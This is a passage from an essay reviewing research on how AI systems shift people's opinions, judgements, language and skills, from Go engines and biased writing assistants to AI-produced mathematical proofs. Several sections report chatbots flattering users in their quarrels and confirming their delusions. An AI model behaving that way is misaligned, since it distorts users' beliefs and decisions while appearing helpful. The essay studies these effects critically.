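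Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but whether it is weak depends on how the AI pools opinions. If the AI gives each of 100 users a weight of 1/100, together they count as one person. The product is then λ₂, and lock-in happens only if users trust the AI's opinion more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount individual opinions more as a group gets larger. Their proof also concerns a quantity that has a true value, so it applies to tastes or moral values only by analogy.

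Go engines that learn only from games against themselves lack the half of this loop in which users influence the system. Even if all professionals adopt the opening that KataGo rates highest, KataGo won't rate it any higher as a result.

The team also simulated the loop in text, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano that held opinions on four controversies from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read all their opinions, and then revised their own. Opinions converged near one extreme or the other on all four topics. But the researchers had told the copies to consult the authority, specified how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. Because every participant was the same model, some of the convergence may also come from leanings they shared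 from the start.

For evidence from real use, they analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused on concepts about morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

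The results are mixed. Variety in these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three model changes the team could examine, though one of these results depended on how they measured variety. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individuals. All six measures pointed towards less variety after a model change, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

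Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new model may be better at some tasks than others and so attract different requests. The messages also show which topics people asked about, and these can narrow while people's opinions stay just as varied. Separating these explanations would require randomised experiments with people.

The loop might also polarize people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* assumes a single AI serves everyone, but users can choose between rival chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that if people choose by their politics, their feedback can make the chatbots diverge.

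### What a preference in a model stands for

In the example with A and B, the user's value for B rises from 0 to 3. A real company would see only that he now clicks on B more often. He might have acquired a taste for it, but he might also have learned something about it, formed a habit or run out of alternatives. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person prefers and how rationally he pursues it. An observer has to assume something about one to infer the other. The same difficulty arises with professionals who switched to the openings that engines rate highest.

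The models also don't adequately represent people who dislike their own preferences, such as someone who enjoys B but wishes he didn't. Franklin and colleagues argue that judging any change requires knowing these preferences about preferences and what people think of the process that formed their preferences. A single number for B can't represent either. Carroll and colleagues admit that their 2024 model can't directly represent such wishes.

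A number also doesn't measure how deep a change goes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology and economics to divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which are relatively persistent. All four can change, but at different speeds and for different reasons. The 2022 recommender simulation deals with momentary wants, as its researchers acknowledge, because they use "preferences" to mean whatever produces the next choice. Moving those around a circle in ten steps is very different from changing what someone believes is worth pursuing. Kanwal and Tran add that measuring preferences can change them, because people's answers depend on whether researchers ask them to choose, rate or put a price on something. This problem would also affect the data that could make the models more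 realistic.

*PRISM-X* is one of the few studies to record the same people's stated preferences before and after heavy use of AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of its participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged them to agree, and the statements were about AI, not about what matters in life. Given the chance to edit their statements, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways. The only wish that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance from AI, which rose from 42.2% in 2023 to 49.8% two years later, perhaps because participants had grown used to it or because more products had begun to offer it.

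## Controlled experiments: whether AI shifts people's judgements and opinions

In the formal models, researchers assume how easily people change, but experiments can measure it. If researchers randomly assign who uses an AI system, any later difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the system rather than from the kind of person who chooses to use it.

Whether an experiment supports Kissinger's claim depends on the task the system was given. If a chatbot is told to change someone's mind and succeeds, this shows that AI can persuade people, but not that it changes them while doing something else. Writing assistants, image generators and advice chatbots are closer to AlphaGo, because their task is to help with a text, a picture or a problem.

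### Writing assistants that take a side

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and hidden instructions made its suggestions favour social media for some of them and criticise it for the rest.

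The assistant changed what people wrote more than what they thought. It roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support the position it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

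Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The assistant had more effect on those who rushed, but it also affected people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences. Few participants noticed the slant, with only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thinking its suggestions were unbalanced.

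Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, later ran two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, as a third group did, had less effect. The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on the death penalty, fracking or another issue weeks before they wrote about it. Those who used a biased assistant moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions didn't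 change.

About 30% of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the users who accepted none started further from the assistant's position than the average user, which makes their shift more surprising.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such tools, suggests an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant supplied the ideas they had to judge. Writers' opinions can shift this way even if they never accept a claim they think is false. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and Williams-Ceci lists other possibilities. People may adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, or the arguments they just saw may come to mind first.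 If the second explanation is right, the effect might be gone within a day.

Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. About three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. The results show how a one-sided assistant can affect its users, but not how one-sided the assistants in ordinary email programs and word processors are.

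### Learning an AI's mistakes

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a bias can also grow without anyone intending it. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, describes experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict these answers. On new groups of faces, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

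The network exaggerated the bias because doing so made its predictions more accurate. People's answers were inconsistent, and when the faces barely predict what someone will answer, the best guess is the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested an extreme case by training a network on random answers, 53% of them "more sad". It learned to choose "more sad" every time, which was the most accurate strategy. When the answers were correct apart from the same slight bias, the network's bias stayed at three percentage points.

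Fifty new participants then judged 300 groups of faces each. They answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also shifted, from "more sad" 49.9% of the time in earlier rounds without the network to 61.4% by the last block of trials with it. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned to judge faces as sadder rather than copying its answers.

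Other participants saw answers from people instead of the network, and some were misled about the source:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | 51.5% on average | No significant rise |

So both the AI's answers and the label "AI" added to the effect. The network's bias was larger than people's and its answers were more consistent, which made the bias easier to learn. Participants may also have assumed that a computer would be better at the task, in which case learning from it would have been reasonable.

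The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about two. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large, which suggests that people are poor at noticing when they are learning from a biased algorithm. The improvement with the accurate algorithm fits the Go records, where professionals improved after they began studying with a far stronger AI.

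Glickman and Sharot also tested an unaltered commercial system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of financial managers, it produced pictures of white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked briefly at the generated pictures, and chose again. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%. Nobody designed Stable Diffusion to teach people about the finance industry, so its influence was a side effect, though it affected a belief about who does a job rather than a value.

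### Advice about dilemmas and quarrels

Moral advice bears more directly on people's values. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers favoured or opposed the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. The researchers then showed people one of these answers with one of two trolley dilemmas. In one, switching a runaway trolley to another track would kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge.

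The advice affected judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, most participants approved of pushing the stranger when the advice favoured it, but not when the advice opposed it. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot hardly reduced its effect. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they believed they would have made still followed it.

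Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, leaving out everyone who later misidentified the adviser or the advice. The result therefore applies to people who had taken in what they read, and the others may have moved less. Because every participant received advice, the study can compare people who read opposite answers, but it can't show how far either answer moved people from the view they would have reached alone.

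People can also change their verdict on the bridge dilemma without changing their values. Most people want to save lives and also think it wrong to use a person as a means. The dilemma forces them to choose between the two in a situation almost nobody has faced, and a few sentences may be enough to change their choice in that one case. If their values had changed, the same people should judge other dilemmas differently weeks later, without seeing any advice.

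*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice was about as influential as an expert's, and it also affected non-moral choices. But decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence, and advice to take a smaller reward immediately had no effect.

Chatbots also advise people on their real quarrels, and often flatter them a good deal. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the community had decided that they had. On average, 11 leading models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases.

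To find out what such answers do to people, they ran two experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined that it was theirs. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Chance decided whether the chatbot was flattering or not, and the flattering one endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Participants then answered on seven-point scales:

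| Flattering compared with non-flattering AI | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were much smaller when people knew the other person and remembered the argument, which is a reason to distrust experiments that rely only on imagined cases. People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot that gave them more, so they don't seem to have discounted the flattery.

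Like Krügel and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues compared people who had received different advice. Some of the gap may be because the other chatbot persuaded people that they had been in the wrong, which could as easily be a benefit of AI as a harm. A third group that thought about the quarrel alone, or talked to a friend, would have helped to show how much each chatbot changed people's views. The researchers also recorded only what people said they would do, and did not check whether they apologised.

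People may become less willing to apologise because their beliefs have changed, even if their values have not. Someone who has become surer that he was right sees less to apologise for, however much he values the friendship. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person less often, so users may have cared as much as before but had less reason to think about that person's side.

### Chatbots told to persuade

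In the largest experiments, the chatbots' goal was to persuade people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive model without extra training, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale.

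Models shifted opinions most when told to provide plenty of facts and evidence, by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods aimed more at values or feelings did worse than the plain instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges personal experiences. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

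This suggests that participants mostly changed their beliefs rather than what they wanted from the government. The new beliefs may be false, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

One of these methods selected the chatbot's replies for their persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion, and the chatbot sent the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small open model from about six points to about nine, matching an ordinary version of GPT-4o. Models that leading companies had already trained for conversation gained only 0.6 of a point on average. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that AI has become more persuasive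 than skilled people in text conversations.

Persuasion can also correct mistakes. Costello and colleagues weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories through conversations with a chatbot, and described the effect as durable. A follow-up, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), found that the conversations also worked when people took the AI for a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognised as AI.

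In the experiment with faces, by contrast, the label "AI" made people follow the answers more. The results may differ because a participant who sees only the answer "more sad" has to decide how far to trust its source, while someone in a conversation can weigh the arguments.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes chats in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, yet warnings about biased writing assistants had no effect. This may be because people in a conversation can dismiss an argument they suspect is biased, while writers have usually read a suggestion before they can decide to ignore it.

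### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

The Go records can't show whether professionals understood the engines' ideas or only memorised patterns. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas inside DeepMind's chess program and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

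AlphaZero has no words for its ideas. It turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations, and Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction among those numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for the simplest vector v, with as many zeros as possible, that satisfied this condition at every move t:

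v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those along a rejected one. The vector therefore represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

To find the vectors that were useful for teaching, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and tested whether it then played better in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped a concept if patterns in human games could account for it as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

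Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers gave no explanations and didn't say which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
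| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. The final puzzles were new, so nobody could have memorised the answers.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly minor detour weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Human players learn early not to trade a queen for less valuable pieces, and the grandmaster described another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept as "not natural".

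The experiment has no control group of grandmasters. Any strong player might start looking for strange moves after seeing a few dozen strange solutions, whatever concept the puzzles illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They did run a control with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions than from positions that shared a concept. Running the same control with people would require more grandmasters, or somewhat weaker players.

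The average gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. It reports 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain of that size would still be unlikely to occur by chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Even so, this study is the best evidence that experts can learn a superhuman program's ideas from examples alone. It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary study with an engine, because Schut and colleagues grouped the positions by idea, and a professional who looks up his mistakes gets no such help. The grandmasters also already shared AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess. They learned new ways to achieve it, which changed how they think about a position but not why they play.

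### How long the effects last

One month after the first of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. Conversations with GPT-4o had initially moved opinions by about ten points, and between 36% and 42% of that effect remained. The remaining shift of roughly four points is large for a nine-minute conversation.

This result comes from a system told to persuade. The experiments on side effects lasted one session or measured only short-term changes, so they don't show whether a writing assistant's influence fades by the next morning or lasts for years. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had used a biased AI in a simulated medical diagnosis task went on to make the same kind of error without its help. This shows that an effect can outlast the assistance, but the study doesn't establish how long it lasts.

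The effects could be larger with daily use than in these experiments. In the experiment with faces, the bias grew from block to block, and someone who writes every email with the same assistant is exposed to its leanings thousands of times. Repetition could also make people more sceptical, or the effect could level off. Adding up the results of single sessions would therefore poorly predict the effect of a year's use.

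In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people different assistants for several months, then take the assistants away and wait before asking any questions. They would also have to measure behaviour as well as opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites work showing that AI can persuade people to take political action, so this is already possible. To detect a change in values, researchers could offer participants the same choices at the start and the end, such as how much of a payment to keep and how much to give to a cause they had said they cared about. They would also have to ask what participants believed about the cause, since a change in those beliefs alone could change how much they gave.

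## Observation of systems in use: language, skill, conversation and mathematics

Millions of people have used chatbots for far longer than any of the experiments lasted. Researchers can look for lasting effects in how these people speak, how well they work and what they let a chatbot decide for them. But these people were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over the same period could explain the results.

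### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as *delve*, *boast* and *meticulous* much more often than people do. *Delve* soon became more common in scientific abstracts, but that may only mean scientists were pasting in ChatGPT's text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for these words in speech. For the latest version of the study, they transcribed podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026 and kept the 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted.

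To estimate how often people would have said *delve* without ChatGPT, the team combined other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour. They weighted these so that their combined use followed that of *delve* before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, *delve* appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated. The increase was just over 30% in business and education podcasts, and there was no clear change in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

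ChatGPT might have learned words that were already becoming more common. To check, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in various earlier months, and found no similar rise. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly used only one of two synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup*. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

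OpenAI gained nothing when podcasters said *delve*, so this is an unusually clear case of influence as a side effect. The effect later reversed for *delve*, whose use declined from mid-2024 until it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all categories, but *boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* stayed popular.

Speakers may have started to avoid *delve* once the press had made it famous as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also use the word less, but if people had merely stopped seeing it, its use in speech should have returned to roughly the old level, and instead it fell below that. This favours avoidance, although the newer models use *delve* even less than people do when they edit text, which could also have reduced its use in speech. The estimate also becomes less reliable the further it runs from 2022. If avoidance is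 the explanation, people can reject an influence once they recognise it. Borrowed opinions are harder to spot than borrowed words, though, and warnings didn't protect the users of biased writing assistants.

Yakura and colleagues don't show that everyone's language is becoming more alike, though they worry that a few AI systems will make it so. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, and a speaker who starts using *delve* without giving up *explore* has a larger vocabulary than before. To measure homogenisation, researchers would have to compare speakers with one another, as they have compared Go players' openings. Written text is a poor guide because documents can become more alike when writers accept suggestions from the same model, even if the writers' own vocabularies stay as varied as before.

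### Endoscopists after months with AI

Losing a skill matters more than picking up a word. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how getting used to this help affected doctors' detection rates when they worked without it. They compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced the system.

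The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

The review lists other possible causes, including longer-term trends, the season and a change in the mix of patients. A change in the mix is a particular problem in this design because, once the AI had arrived, the centres examined some patients with it and some without. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer, and doctors' detection rates without AI would have fallen even if their skill had not. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower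 detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the same technology, also advises caution about the finding.

If the decline is real, it is the opposite of what happened in Go, where professionals played better without help after they began to study with engines. The way people used the AI may explain the difference. Go professionals consult an engine between games but have to find their own moves during play. The endoscopists had the AI beside them as they worked, so they could search less carefully. In this they resemble the students at the online Go school who looked at the engine during games. Researchers could test this explanation by having some endoscopists use the AI only to review recordings of finished examinations.

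### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

A doctor who becomes worse at detection still knows what he is looking for. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on his values. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still do both. Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, looked instead for conversations in which a chatbot might distort what people believe, how they judge right and wrong, or what they do.

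The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the transcripts. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each of three categories. The ratings measure a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, whether or not it did so. The model also checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

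| Potential distortion | What a severe case looks like | Moderate or severe conversations grouped for closer study | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 7,883 | None found |
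| Actions | The user lets the chatbot make many decisions in different parts of life | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

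In most cases Claude agreed with what users already suspected rather than inventing falsehoods, and they built on its agreement. Some believed they were targets of organised surveillance, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". In the conversations about value judgements, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude gave verdicts. Others had Claude write messages for them and sent these word for word, and a few came back to say "it wasn't me".

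Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential in any category more often than of conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was far below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because the sign was often that they expressed regret. So users can rate a chatbot down for bad advice, but only if they discover that the advice was bad. A company that trained a model on these ratings would reward some of the behaviour the study warns about, as happened in the simulations of chatbots trained on approval. However, the ratings don't show how users would have responded to a more careful answer, and people who ask for a verdict may just be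 pleased to get one.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months, and the people giving ratings may also have changed. As models make fewer simple errors, fewer users click thumbs down on broken code, so personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations.

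The rates are rough. On a test set, the model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the highest rate reported.

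Inferring harm is even harder, because each transcript covers a single conversation and seldom shows what the user believed beforehand or did afterwards. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may have thought so for years, and if Claude had not agreed with him, he might have found people on a forum who did. Comparing him with a similar person who talked to a more sceptical chatbot would help to separate Claude's influence from that of his own history.

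Value judgements are the category closest to Kissinger's claim, and the only one in which Sharma and colleagues found no sign of actual distortion in the December sample. They warn against reading this as good news, because their method depends on users saying that something went wrong. Like the interviews with Go players, it would miss anyone whose values had changed completely. The finding is therefore consistent with either no change in values or changes that nobody noticed.

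### Mathematics after the October proofs

Mathematicians discuss what they value far more openly than chatbot users do, and events in 2026 gave them reason to. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the first rumblings came with AlphaGo. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems, although Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

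Five days later, in the post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson described a dinner at which he and his guests sat with their phones out, waiting for the next proof to appear. He also mentioned a result that Yupan Liu had recently obtained with the help of AI. In a quantum interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy party tries to convince a checker by exchanging quantum messages. Liu proved that two messages are as powerful as any larger number that stays within practical limits. In 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in the field, but Aaronson wrote, "I had to remind myself it had even happened."

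Liu's theorem is as true and as deep as it would have been in 2025, and Aaronson's account of why it matters hasn't changed. But its standing among other results fell, because there were suddenly so many of them. This resembles Jang Kang-myoung's point about Go, that other people's use of AI can change what a person's work is worth without changing what he cares about.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

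The Jacobian conjecture shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. It concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Since 1939 mathematicians had wondered whether a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point can always be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Fable. It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into these three:

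- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Readers can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore can't be reversed as a whole, because the result doesn't determine the starting point. A longer calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Since it is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

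In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that the example looks "like a massive miracle". The determinant could have contained 1,329 terms besides the constant, but they all cancel. The calculation confirms that they cancel but doesn't show why. Tao also wanted an explanation, so he took a geometric one that others had found afterwards and rewrote it with less advanced mathematics and as few unexplained coincidences as he could. In August he posted *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026), about a different conjecture.

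Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, felt that the same thing was missing. "It would be nice to be able to tell a story," he said in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could reproduce the result from the idea.

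Mathematicians have an advantage here over Go players, whose engines provide a win rate without reasons. A reader can question each step of a proof, replace it or explain it to somebody else. This allowed Tao to turn an AI's result into something people can learn from.

The advantage shrinks as proofs get longer and stranger. One of the October manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which she calls the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the construction achieves, and it pieced together the answer from claims throughout the paper. KataGo can't answer such questions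 for a Go player, but Moshkovitz then depended on one AI system to understand the work of another.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Reading them at one line a second without sleeping would take 201 days. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Meanwhile, he assumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. He has reason to, since by his count nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed.

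This comes close to Kissinger's fear that experts would accept a machine's results without following the thought behind them. However, mathematicians also relied on theorems whose proofs they had never read when all the proofs were human, and Aaronson treats his trust as temporary. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reject even temporary trust. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand something from, so the AI's work doesn't qualify. Their definition describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis any less settled, and people can rely on the result in their own work today.

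### What counts as an achievement

The view that mathematics is for understanding is much older than these systems. The mathematician Bill Thurston argued more than 30 years ago that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Thurston and explains that in mathematical careers, credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. Bessis once announced his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide, without writing down the proof, and hoped that some young mathematician would develop it. He realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up.

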